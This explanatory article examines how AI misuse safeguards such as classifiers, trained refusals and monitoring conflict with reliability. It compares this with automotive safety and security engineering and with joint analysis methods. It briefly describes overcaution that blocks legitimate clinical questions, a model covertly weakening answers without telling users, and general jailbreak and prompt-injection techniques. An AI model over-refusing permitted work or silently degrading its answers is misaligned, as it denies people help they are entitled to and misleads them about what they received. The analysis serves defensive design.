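# Conflicts between misuse safeguards and reliability goals in deployed AI systems

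## What misuse safeguards and reliability goals are, and how they conflict

A misuse safeguard is any measure for stopping people from using an AI system to cause harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train the models to refuse dangerous requests, automatically filter inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and close abusers' accounts. These measures also affect people who mean no harm. Suppose a hospital toxicologist treating a poisoned patient asks an AI assistant what dose of a drug is lethal. The assistant blocks the question, as the safeguard's designers intended, because a poisoner might ask it in the same words.

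Specialists in medical AI disagree about whether an assistant should answer questions about lethal drug doses. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for language models in healthcare, lists a request to define the lethal dose of morphine among its examples of medically safe questions that sound alarming, and treats a refusal as exaggerated caution. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a clinical assistant, built for poorly resourced hospitals, that is designed to refuse such requests. Its designers worried more that a small model would give a clinician a wrong number than that someone would use the answer to poison a person.

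Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends and includes a good deal of medicine, biology and computer security. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug researcher and a poisoner might ask some of the same questions about that venom. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 hands dual-use toxicology requests to the less capable Opus 5 but keeps everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. A hospital toxicologist's question about a lethal dose falls somewhere between those descriptions, and its wording alone does not show that a toxicologist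 wrote it.

### The layers a request passes through

Developers layer several safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes AI developers adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, provides the most detailed catalogue of these layers in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

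Account checks happen before the user sends any text. The developer may verify a customer's identity, limit access by country or sort customers into tiers. These checks can block users or loosen later safeguards for them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines. Anthropic also considers how much it trusts an account when it tunes its filters, so two users may get different outcomes for the same question.

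Next, an input classifier, a smaller automated system, scores the request for signs of forbidden use. Some classifiers are language models given a plain instruction such as "does this text contain harmful content?". Others are models trained on labelled examples. Linear probes, simple formulas that pick out patterns in the main model's internal calculations, need the least computation. If the score crosses a threshold, the system may block the request, reroute it to a less capable model (a fallback), or pause the conversation until the user edits the message. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also stops more legitimate requests. A false block is a legitimate request that a safeguard refuses, reroutes or degrades. Anthropic's classifiers cover everything that enters the model, including files, search results and stored memory, so an attached case report could trigger a block even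 if the toxicologist's own question was harmless.

Simple word matching can do the same job, with some care. The screen in *Aletheia* runs before the model starts and refuses an input only if it contains both a signal that marks the text as a request and one that marks a hazard. If it checked only for hazard words, it would reject an ordinary note recording an antibiotic dose that a nurse had already given. In a test on 21 new inputs, the screen refused nine and passed twelve, all correctly. This is encouraging, but twelve correct passes are statistically compatible with a true false-block rate as high as 22 per cent.

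The model may still refuse a request that gets through, either by declining altogether or by answering in part with a warning. Developers train this behaviour by showing the model examples of requests it should decline, then rewarding responses that human or AI raters prefer. The training changes how the model behaves but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, which is why jailbreaks are possible. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for instance by rephrasing a forbidden request, splitting it into harmless-looking steps or placing it in an unrelated context. Developers patch the jailbreaks they find, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that patching can go too far and leave a model that declines legitimate medical questions.

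An output classifier then checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can withhold the reply or cut it off midway. It can catch a request whose purpose was well disguised, because the dangerous content has to appear in the reply. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

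Monitoring comes last, after the system has sent its answer. Staff and automated tools search the logs for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a harmful project spread over many requests or accounts. Monitoring cannot take back the answer, but it can lead to human review, a closed account or, in severe cases, a report to the police. It also raises privacy concerns, and it could make legitimate users look suspicious, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day.

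Attackers still get past these layers at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The layers also block some legitimate requests, and these errors can add up because each request has to pass every layer. Suppose that the input classifier, the trained refusal and the output classifier each wrongly stop 2 per cent of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, the three together stop 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If the same alarming words trigger all three, the total stays nearer 2 per cent, but a disguise that gets past one layer will probably get past the others too.

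### What users count on

People who depend on an AI system count on three things, and a safeguard can damage each of them.

Availability means the system gives a usable answer when someone needs it. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, the system automatically falls back to another model and shows users which model answered. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface get this fallback only if they set it up. Without it, according to Anthropic, a blocked request returns a stop reason and status code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success. A hospital program that checks only the code could record the request as completed and show the clinician an empty box.

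Correctness means the answer is right and as good as the user has been led to expect. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page technical document (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Users who received a weakened answer could not distinguish it from the model's best answer. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

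Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on a technology blog, shows why the hidden version had been attractive. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false blocks. By choosing the hidden version, Anthropic had protected availability at the expense of correctness.

User safety means that the user does not come to harm through what the system says, does or withholds. The output classifier can put users at risk by stopping an answer halfway. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions from a public benchmark into Fable 5 during the first days after its release. The system did not reroute 257 of the questions at the outset, but a safety interruption cut off the answers to 21 of those partway.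 The researchers found this more worrying than rerouting, because the reader sees the first part of a clinical answer without the qualification that usually follows. For example, a reply could give the maximum daily amount of a painkiller and stop before the warning about liver disease. The study did not follow any users, so it does not show whether the interruptions harmed anyone.

### Safety and security

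Engineers in older fields distinguish safety, which is protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number that she calculates from the text and that Bob can recalculate. The checksum exposes accidental damage, but it is useless against an attacker, who, unlike noise, can adapt to the defence by altering the text and calculating a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, a similar number that also depends on a secret key the attacker does not have.

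Writers on AI often use "safety" to mean both misuse safeguards and reliability goals. Lin and colleagues connect this usage to the field's early concern with protecting humanity from very powerful future systems, which was broad enough to cover almost any harm. They point out that the main International AI Safety Report of January 2025 counts preventing nefarious use as part of safety.

Misuse is also hard to classify because specialists distinguish safety from security in different ways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile surroundings from harming the system. By that definition, a chatbot that helps a poisoner has a safety problem. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, so a poisoner's deliberate attempt to get around the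 filters is a security problem. Intent is the more useful test for someone designing a misuse safeguard, because a person trying to misuse the system will reword the request and try again. Under that test, misuse safeguards are security measures, and reliability goals correspond roughly to accident prevention in a factory or vehicle. The comparison is loose because some reliability failures, such as an essay-writing tool going down for an hour, are a nuisance but hardly a hazard.

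### Four ways the measures can interact

Engineers who design industrial plants have terms for how safety and security measures affect each other. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015), a paper on industrial control systems, lists independence, conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement and antagonism, and credits these four relations to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010).

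A misuse safeguard and a reliability measure are independent when neither affects the other. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. This safeguard does not affect a user who asks Claude to explain an answer or walk through a piece of code. But the independence holds only for such users, because an auditor who wanted the verbatim reasoning would be blocked.

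Conditional dependency means that safety relies on security, or the reverse. Many assistants read web pages and documents on a user's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text there that the model follows as though the user had written it. Lin and colleagues note that a successful injection can make a model produce harmful instructions or misinformation, so a user's safety depends on defences against an attacker the user never sees. Availability can also depend on security. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Its choice gave users in other fields earlier access but restricted what biologists could do with the model.

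Misuse safeguards and reliability goals sometimes reinforce each other, because one measure can serve both. A filter that keeps poisoning instructions from a murderer could also keep them from a person thinking of suicide. People in acute distress often ask about methods of self-harm without saying that they are in distress. *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, found that models were more likely to give neutral, accurate or even instructional answers to such indirect questions, with little or no assessment of the risk.

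Antagonism means that the measures conflict. The standard example, which *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses throughout, is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but also traps people in a fire. Similarly, passwords on medical records protect patients' data but slow down staff in an emergency. The toxicologist's blocked question is also an example of antagonism.

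A conflict between security and reliability may stay hidden until something breaks. In October 2021 a faulty update took all of Facebook's services offline for about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, show how a security response made the outage worse by disabling remote access to the servers, so engineers had to go to the machines in person to repair them.

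Li and Hankin use arithmetic to define when safety and security reinforce each other and when they conflict. Engineers first list the conditions that make a system safe and those that make it unsafe. The safety degree of the system in a given state is Δa = a − ã, where a is the number of safe conditions that hold and ã the number of unsafe ones. The security degree, Δe = e − ẽ, is calculated the same way from lists of secure and insecure conditions. A change to the system is reinforcing if one degree rises and the other does not fall, and conflicting if one rises while the other falls. If "a clinician gets a correct answer" is on the safe list and "a poisoner gets no answer" is on the secure list, a classifier that blocks both people raises Δe by one and lowers Δa by one. The method reliably detects the conflict once the lists are complete, but it offers little help in resolving it because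 every condition counts the same, whether a life or a minor convenience depends on it.

*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications on safety and security, found that researchers concentrate on impairment and antagonism and scarcely analyse synergies. The size of the literature on conflict is therefore poor evidence of how common conflict is. The same safeguard can also affect people differently. A block that keeps a toxicologist from getting an answer may protect someone in crisis who asks the same question, and a developer who removes the block removes it for both.

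## What carmakers learned about safety and security working against each other

Carmakers have spent more than a decade protecting cars from both accidents and attackers. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units or controllers, which run the brakes, airbags and door locks and exchange messages over an internal network. A measure that blocks forged messages to the brakes can also delay genuine ones.

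### Two standards and two analyses

For a long time, car security meant preventing theft. The European Commission has required electronic immobilisers in all cars sold since 1995, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars*. Safety engineers dealt with faults. Menon and Vidalis observe in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that they commonly assumed nobody would interfere with their systems, because the systems had no outside connection or ran specialised software.

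ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, dates from 2011 and reflects that division. It requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers imagine a function going wrong in a particular driving situation, such as the brakes coming on at full force on a motorway. They rate how badly people could be hurt (severity, S1 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. If the unwanted braking gets the top rating on all three scales (3 + 4 + 3 = 10), the engineers must develop and test the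 braking function to the strictest standard.

Some researchers were already worried about attackers. In a European project that began in July 2008, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues wrote *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, which derived security requirements from imagined attacks. The risk became much harder to ignore in July 2015, when two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter for *Wired* drove it on a motorway near St Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile network connection and rewrote the software on a chip that linked the system to the car's internal network, which let them send commands to other controllers. They cut the transmission in traffic and later, at low speed, disabled the brakes.

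Within days of the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, using the procedure carmakers use for faulty airbags. But no part of the Jeep had broken, and its controllers had obeyed correctly formatted messages from an unauthorized sender. Scientific American's *Car Thieves Can Hack into Today's Computerized Vehicles* explains that the devices in a car trust each other, so an attacker who reaches one computer can easily reach the rest. After the Jeep case, a carmaker could hardly call its brakes safe without considering whether an attacker could operate them.

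The industry modelled its security work on its safety work. *Safe and Secure Development* (Von Wedel and Arndt, 2018) describes SAE J3061, an early guide to car cybersecurity, as intentionally very similar to the safety standard ISO 26262. Its successor, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), United Nations regulation R155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment and a cybersecurity management system for type approval, the permission to sell a model.

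In a TARA, engineers list what is worth protecting, describe the damage an attack could do, and trace the paths an attacker could take. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) follows one such path from a car's Bluetooth connection through a chain of controllers. The engineers then rate the impact of each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They combine impact with a rating of how feasible the attack is to determine the risk. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes one method that scores feasibility by how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim must act.

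The same collision can therefore appear in both analyses. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* uses unintended full braking at high speed, caused by forged messages to the brake controller, as its example of damage, and takes the safety rating from ISO 26262. The two analyses differ in how they rate likelihood. A HARA gives a low exposure rating to a situation that cars rarely encounter, such as an icy bend at night. This is reasonable for a random fault, but an attacker can wait until the car reaches such a bend.

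Each analysis also produces its own requirements. A HARA might require a brake command to take effect within a fixed time, while a TARA might require a controller to reject any command it cannot verify. Both rules are sensible, but verifying a command takes time and could delay braking past the limit. Glas, Gebauer and colleagues (2015) warned early on, in *Automotive safety and security integration challenges*, that running the two processes side by side with different experts would leave contradictions to resolve.

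The standards do tell the two groups to talk to each other. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which security experts collect the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety and compare them with the safety experts' list of hazards. This helps complete both lists, but it helps less with choosing remedies, because two teams can agree on everything that might go wrong and still choose conflicting measures.

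Separate analyses can also miss harm that needs both a fault and an attack. *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing* (Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that compares its camera data with its radar data. In the paper's model, tampering with the camera alone does not stop the car from braking, because the radar data exposes it. But if the radar is also sending wrong values, the tampering can disable emergency braking. In a joint analysis, engineers look for such combinations.

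### Message authentication and late braking

Many cars send brake data over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a cheap shared connection whose designers did not plan for attackers. A standard CAN message carries up to eight bytes of data and an identifier that sets its priority, but no proof of who sent it. If two controllers start sending at once, the message with the higher priority goes first.

The usual remedy is a message authentication code, as in Alice's message to Bob. On CAN, an eight-byte code fills a second frame, so a protected message occupies the network for twice as long. In *A Periodic Authentication Scheme for Safety/Security Co-Design on CAN Buses* (2023), Zhang, Krishna Murthy and colleagues measured the delay by sending about 10,000 messages between small Arduino computers. Messages took an average of about 1.6 milliseconds (ms) end to end with encryption alone, and 2.5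 ms with authentication added.

Codes can delay a brake message by more than the extra millisecond of processing, because the message also has to wait for others, which may carry codes too. In the following illustrative example, the frame time of 0.25 ms comes from Zhang and colleagues' simulation, and the other figures are invented. A brake message has 10 ms to arrive. When it is ready, a low-priority frame has just started and sixteen messages with higher priority are waiting. Processing at both ends takes 1 ms without a code and 2 ms with one.

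| Messages with a code | Frame in progress | Sixteen messages ahead | Brake message | Processing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 ms | 4 ms | 0.25 ms | 1 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Brake message only | 0.25 ms | 4 ms | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 6.75 ms |
| Brake message and the sixteen ahead | 0.25 ms | 8 ms | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 10.75 ms |

If the brake team tested only its own code, it would measure an extra 1.25 ms and approve the change. The message misses its deadline only when the other teams protect their messages as well, which may happen late in development. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) describes security engineers who take part from the beginning but do not consider the effect on the safety case. They therefore propose mechanisms with unreasonable delays, and fewer solutions remain by the time anyone notices.

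One late message hardly matters, since a car at 100 km/h travels only about 28 centimetres in 10 ms. Repeated delays are dangerous because they leave the brake controller working from old readings.

Authentication can also make a controller reject genuine messages. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the sender and receivers keep a counter that goes up with every message, so that receivers can reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and replayed. If a controller restarted with the wrong count, it would reject genuine messages until the counters matched again.

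Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which only one message in every *n* carries an authentication code. For the messages in between, the receiver discards any reading that has changed faster than the car physically could. A larger *n* leaves more room on the network, so the deadline sets a minimum for *n*. Security sets a maximum, because each unauthenticated message lets an attacker push the reading a little further off. If the system can tolerate an error of β and the check allows a change of T per message, *n* can be at most β/T, rounded down. In their braking example, T is 1.46 m/s² as the brakes are taking hold. If the tolerance were 6 m/s², a figure chosen here for illustration, *n* could be at most 4. If the network were so busy that the deadline required an *n* of at least 6, no value of *n* would meet both requirements, and the engineers would need a faster network or less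 traffic.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who feeds the brake controller false readings so that it brakes too gently. Under attack, a car that normally stopped in about 67 metres needed about 72 metres when every fifth message carried a code, and about 150 metres when none did. They recommend authenticating between one message in five and one in ten. They deliberately simulated a pessimistic case, in which every forged reading passes the plausibility check and the controller always uses it instead of the true one. The measured delays are probably pessimistic too, because the researchers expect dedicated encryption hardware to cut them drastically.

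Zhang and colleagues warn that their plausibility check can itself endanger safety by discarding messages whose values fall outside the permitted range. Discarding a genuine reading this way is like a false block in an AI system.

### Doors that must open after a crash

A car's doors should stay locked against a thief but open for rescuers after a crash. KrASIA's *Why car doors may fail to open after a crash* describes a common sequence. When a sensor detects a severe impact, the airbags inflate and the doors lock to help keep the occupants in place. The system unlocks the doors once the car has stopped, but someone still has to pull the handle to open them.

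For the doors to unlock after a crash, the locks need to receive signals from the crash sensors, and a thief who had reached the car's internal network might forge those signals to get in. Unlocking the doors only once the car has stopped doesn't prevent this, because a parked car has already stopped. Engineers could add a rule that the car must have been moving a few seconds earlier. That would stop the thief, but it would also leave the doors locked for a family sitting in a parked car when a lorry hits it.

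Carmakers could also authenticate the crash signal, but that would add another part that has to survive the impact. According to *Impact sensing door unlock system*, a page from a Kia owner's manual, the doors may already fail to unlock if there is a problem with the battery or the locking mechanism.

Regulators and testers have prioritised escape after a crash. UNECE's *Proposal for Supplement 3 to the 03 series of amendments* (2013), a change to the United Nations rules on side impacts, provided for locks that open automatically to let people out. CTIF's *Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol*, from an international firefighters' association, says that Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme, has checked since 2023 whether locked doors unlock after an impact. The programme now also requires electrically powered outside handles to keep working. The rules are still developing, and in May 2026 a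 United Nations working party received proposed terms of reference for work on emergency door opening.

### Diagnostic access

Mechanics plug a diagnostic tool into the car to read fault codes, operate individual parts and install software. An attacker can use the same functions. Miller and Valasek disabled the Jeep's brakes with a service command that mechanics use to remove air from the brake lines. The car accepted the command only at low speed, so the attack could not disable the brakes on the motorway. This restriction did not hinder mechanics, because they do this work while the car is parked.

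Restricting access to certain people is harder. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* reports a flaw in an anti-theft device that could let thieves unlock a car over Bluetooth. Once inside, they could start the engine with tools available to locksmiths. A manufacturer could make such tools work only with its permission, but then a locksmith helping a stranded driver would need that permission too.

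A threat analysis that lists only owners, garages and thieves would miss some of the people who may lose access. The European Mobility Group (2023), whose members adapt vehicles for people with disabilities, warns that stronger cybersecurity could block its members from the electronics they need to modify. Some people who now drive safely might then be unable to drive at all. The group is defending its members' business, but the problem is real for drivers who need hand controls connected to an electronic accelerator.

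### Conflicts across the life of a system

Some of these security measures damage safety but can be adjusted, like the codes that delay a brake message. Other requirements cannot be met together at all, like a minimum *n* of 6 and a maximum of 4. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) include both kinds in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, a study of braking systems that starts from a HARA and a TARA. They build on the older idea of feature interaction, in which two functions work well separately but cause problems together. They use a simple logical model to consider whether a system continues to meet its requirements as it changes, and they classify the ways in which requirements interact.

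The study is conceptual, so it gives engineers a way to reason about a design but no evidence of how often real cars have these conflicts. It suggests that this reasoning can help even in projects that do not use formal logic. In the CAN example, the brake team would recheck its deadline whenever another team added a code.

Menon and Vidalis look beyond design and list conflicts from the first requirements to incident response. The table shows some of them.

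| Stage | Usual safety practice | Usual security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Use several different backup systems, so that one fault cannot disable them all | Avoid a complicated supply chain, because each supplier gives attackers another way in |
| Design | Keep timing predictable | Add random delays, so that attackers cannot work out a key by timing the encryption |
| Maintenance | Revalidate the system after a change | Update promptly as threats emerge |
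| Incident response | Keep essential functions running while the wider system reaches a safe state | Isolate a compromised system or switch it off |
| Incident response | Stop harm as soon as possible | Sometimes let an attack continue, to gather evidence or protect more valuable assets |
| After an incident | Share details of accidents and near misses widely | Limit details that could help other attackers |

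Safety and security engineers calculate risk differently. Safety engineers often multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequences and treat the two as independent. Menon and Vidalis point out that this assumption fails for attacks, because a more damaging attack may be more attractive to attackers. If a design change doubles the harm a failure could do, the risk doubles as long as the likelihood stays the same. But if the greater harm also makes an attack twice as likely, the risk quadruples.

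Menon and Vidalis present the list as a guide to where conflicts may arise, and stress that a system need not have all of them. They propose defence in depth, in which engineers choose the better measure for one discipline, then add another layer to deal with the weakness this creates in the other. For example, a team that delays a software update to test it properly might temporarily restrict outside connections. Menon and Vidalis left a case study of the approach for future work. An extra layer can cause delays and false blocks of its own, so the team has to count those before treating the conflict as solved.

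### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI systems can have the same organisational problem as cars, where separate groups write requirements for the same brakes. With an AI system, the groups may belong to different companies. For example, Anthropic decides how its classifiers report a blocked request, and a hospital's software supplier decides what the clinician sees. Both could do their jobs correctly and the clinician could still see the empty box.

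In AI systems, as in cars, these conflicts can be discovered late. Researchers found the interrupted health answers in Fable 5 after the model was released to the public. The CAN example suggests one reason testing before release can miss such problems. A team that checks only its own classifier, like the brake team that timed only its own code, does not see the false blocks that add up across layers.

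Shared components create a similar tension in cars and AI. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues explain that safety engineers like widely used parts because their faults are well known, but an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit it wherever the part is used. Many AI products run on the same few models. A jailbreak that works in one product may work in another, and a classifier that wrongly blocks questions about snake venom can block them for every hospital that relies on it.

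The comparison with cars is weaker for choosing a safe response. A car that detects a problem can often slow down and stop, and once it is stationary at the roadside, most of the danger has usually passed. Stopping is not always safe, however. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed an experimental self-driving vehicle and treated too many emergency stops as a hazard, noting that an attacker might trigger one in the middle of a junction. When an AI system refuses to answer, the refusal does not reduce a danger the user already faces, such as a poisoned patient whose condition is getting worse.

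Cars and AI systems also tend to distribute harm differently. In the Jeep, forged commands and any security measure that slowed the brakes both endangered the driver, so engineers could weigh two risks to the same person. An AI misuse safeguard mostly protects third parties, such as the poisoner's intended victim, while a false block harms the user, so reducing the risk to one group can increase the risk to the other.

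A closer comparison is Transport for London's study of automatic braking for buses, where a false alarm can injure passengers and a missed detection can injure a pedestrian. A more cautious braking profile would hurt fewer passengers but prevent fewer injuries to pedestrians, who are more likely to be seriously hurt or killed. One option it considered would have kept a limit of one false alarm per 600,000 kilometres. AI developers face the same kind of choice, but they cannot simply adopt that limit. In *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, Berdich and Groza found few answers about what error rates would be acceptable even for attacks on car braking systems.

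Attackers can also work faster against AI systems than against cars. Miller and Valasek needed months of work and a car to practise on, whereas a jailbreaker with an account can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon and may find a way round a new patch within days. Developers can also respond faster, because they can change a hosted model centrally, while Fiat Chrysler had to update the software in 1.4 million vehicles. But a feasibility rating that stays roughly right for a year for a car may be wrong within a week for an AI system. If a developer has accepted a certain number of false blocks because a classifier stops a particular attack, a new jailbreak can let that attack through while the classifier continues to block legitimate users.

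## How to find the conflicts with a joint analysis

In a joint analysis, engineers use one model of the system to study both accidents and attacks, so they can see when a remedy for one makes the other worse. They still have to distinguish accidents from attacks. In *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the Chinese word for both safety and security, Zhao (2026) warns that reviewers who call everything a "safety problem" may check a self-driving car's list of hazards and never ask whether an attacker could get a false software update past the signature check.

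Engineers can look for conflicts by analysing who controls what, by filling in tables of failures and attacks, or by drawing trees that show how failures and attacks combine. Fewer methods help resolve the conflicts. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, cite a survey of 68 methods, 49 of which did not address how to resolve a conflict.

### Control structures: STPA and STPA-Sec

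System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands and feedback in a system. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between parts can cause accidents even when no part has failed. Thomas (2018), the handbook's co-author, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on landing at Warsaw in September 1993. Its software used the weight on the landing gear and the wheel speed to determine whether the aircraft had landed. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid over the wet runway, so the reverse thrusters stayed off for nine seconds. By then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

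An STPA has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback returns. Third, they ask when each command, or control action, would be unsafe. Thomas (2020) lists four standard cases to check for this step, asking whether a hazard could result if: the controller does not give the command; the controller gives it; the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order; or the command stops too soon or lasts too long. Fourth, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent it.

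The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps these steps and adds deliberate causes. Martin, Bramberger and colleagues, in *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, applied it to the battery of a hybrid car. One unsafe action was an excessive charging request sent while the car was plugged in. A faulty temperature sensor could cause this, as could an attacker who altered messages between the car and the charger. A car owner who leases the battery, and so cares little how long it lasts, might also cause it by hacking the car to charge faster. Martin and colleagues point out that a separate safety analysis would miss the owner's hack because it considers only faults. A separate security analysis would look for breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability without showing which of them could start a fire.

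STPA takes time and needs people who know the whole system, including how staff use it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and mainly used where lives are at stake. The effort can still be worthwhile. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time, spent five months analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

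The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, warn that different analysts working from the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Thomas (2025) reports that a more formal procedure for the fourth step makes the results more repeatable and often catches flaws that nobody knew about, though it takes longer to teach. Neither the standard procedure nor the more formal one shows how likely each cause is.

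### Tables and trees

To rank failures, engineers often start with a Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) table. For each function of the system, they write down how it could fail, why, and with what effect. They score each failure's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores. Suppose a blocked request leaves a clinician with an empty box. With invented scores of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for difficulty of detection, the product is 216. If the application showed an error message instead, the detection score might fall to 1 and the product to 24.

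Failure Modes, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) adds attacks to this table. SAHARA (Security-Aware HARA) adds security threats to the carmakers' hazard analysis. Engineers can look for attacks with a checklist such as STRIDE, whose six kinds of threat include tampering with data and denial of service. The multiplied score is less useful for attacks because the occurrence score in an FMEA describes how often parts fail, not how often someone attacks them, as Nigam and colleagues note. A table also covers one part at a time, so it can miss harm that happens only when two things go wrong together.

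An attack-fault tree shows which combinations of accidental failures and attacks lead to an unwanted event. The event is at the top, and the tree branches down to basic causes, each either an accidental failure or a step by an attacker. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, gives the example of a bank robbery, which needs both a disabled alarm and an open vault. A robber can hack the alarm or cut the power, or the power may fail by accident. A robber can crack the vault, or someone may leave it open. Three ways to lose the alarm and two ways to open the vault make six minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that lead to the top event. In one of the six, the power fails by accident while the vault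 has been left open, so the robber doesn't have to disable the alarm or crack the vault.

An AND gate often represents a backup or a cross-check, such as the comparison of camera and radar data in emergency braking. In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues generated trees with such gates from the design of a motorway driving system. In that system, a wrong position gets through only if the satellite signal and the car's own sensors are wrong at the same time and roughly agree.

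| Method | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA and STPA-Sec | People who know the whole system and how staff use it | Unsafe commands, their causes, and requirements | How likely each cause is |
| FMVEA and SAHARA | A list of functions and a list of threats | A ranked table of failures and attacks | Harm from combinations of causes |
| Attack-fault trees | One unwanted event and a good knowledge of what leads to it | The smallest combinations that cause it and, with numbers, how often | Any unwanted event that nobody chose to analyse |

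Teams can combine these methods. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) mentions a railway study that used attack trees to work out detailed scenarios and FMVEA to identify their effects and rate the risk. But a combined tree does not automatically expose a conflict between remedies. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods and found that most merged attack trees with fault trees without adding a new way to represent how safety and security interact. For example, the same locked door may appear in a tree for burglary and a tree for fire, but someone still has to notice the overlap.

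### Comparing remedies with TOMSAC

TOMSAC, short for Trade-Off Management between Safety And Cyber security, is a method for cars that makes this comparison a routine task. The safety and security teams keep their own analyses (HARA and TARA) and meet the developers at seven points:

1. Before the analysis, they agree on roles, schedules and the regulations that apply.
2. After assessing the risks, they check that their goals protect every important part of the system and look for goals that conflict.
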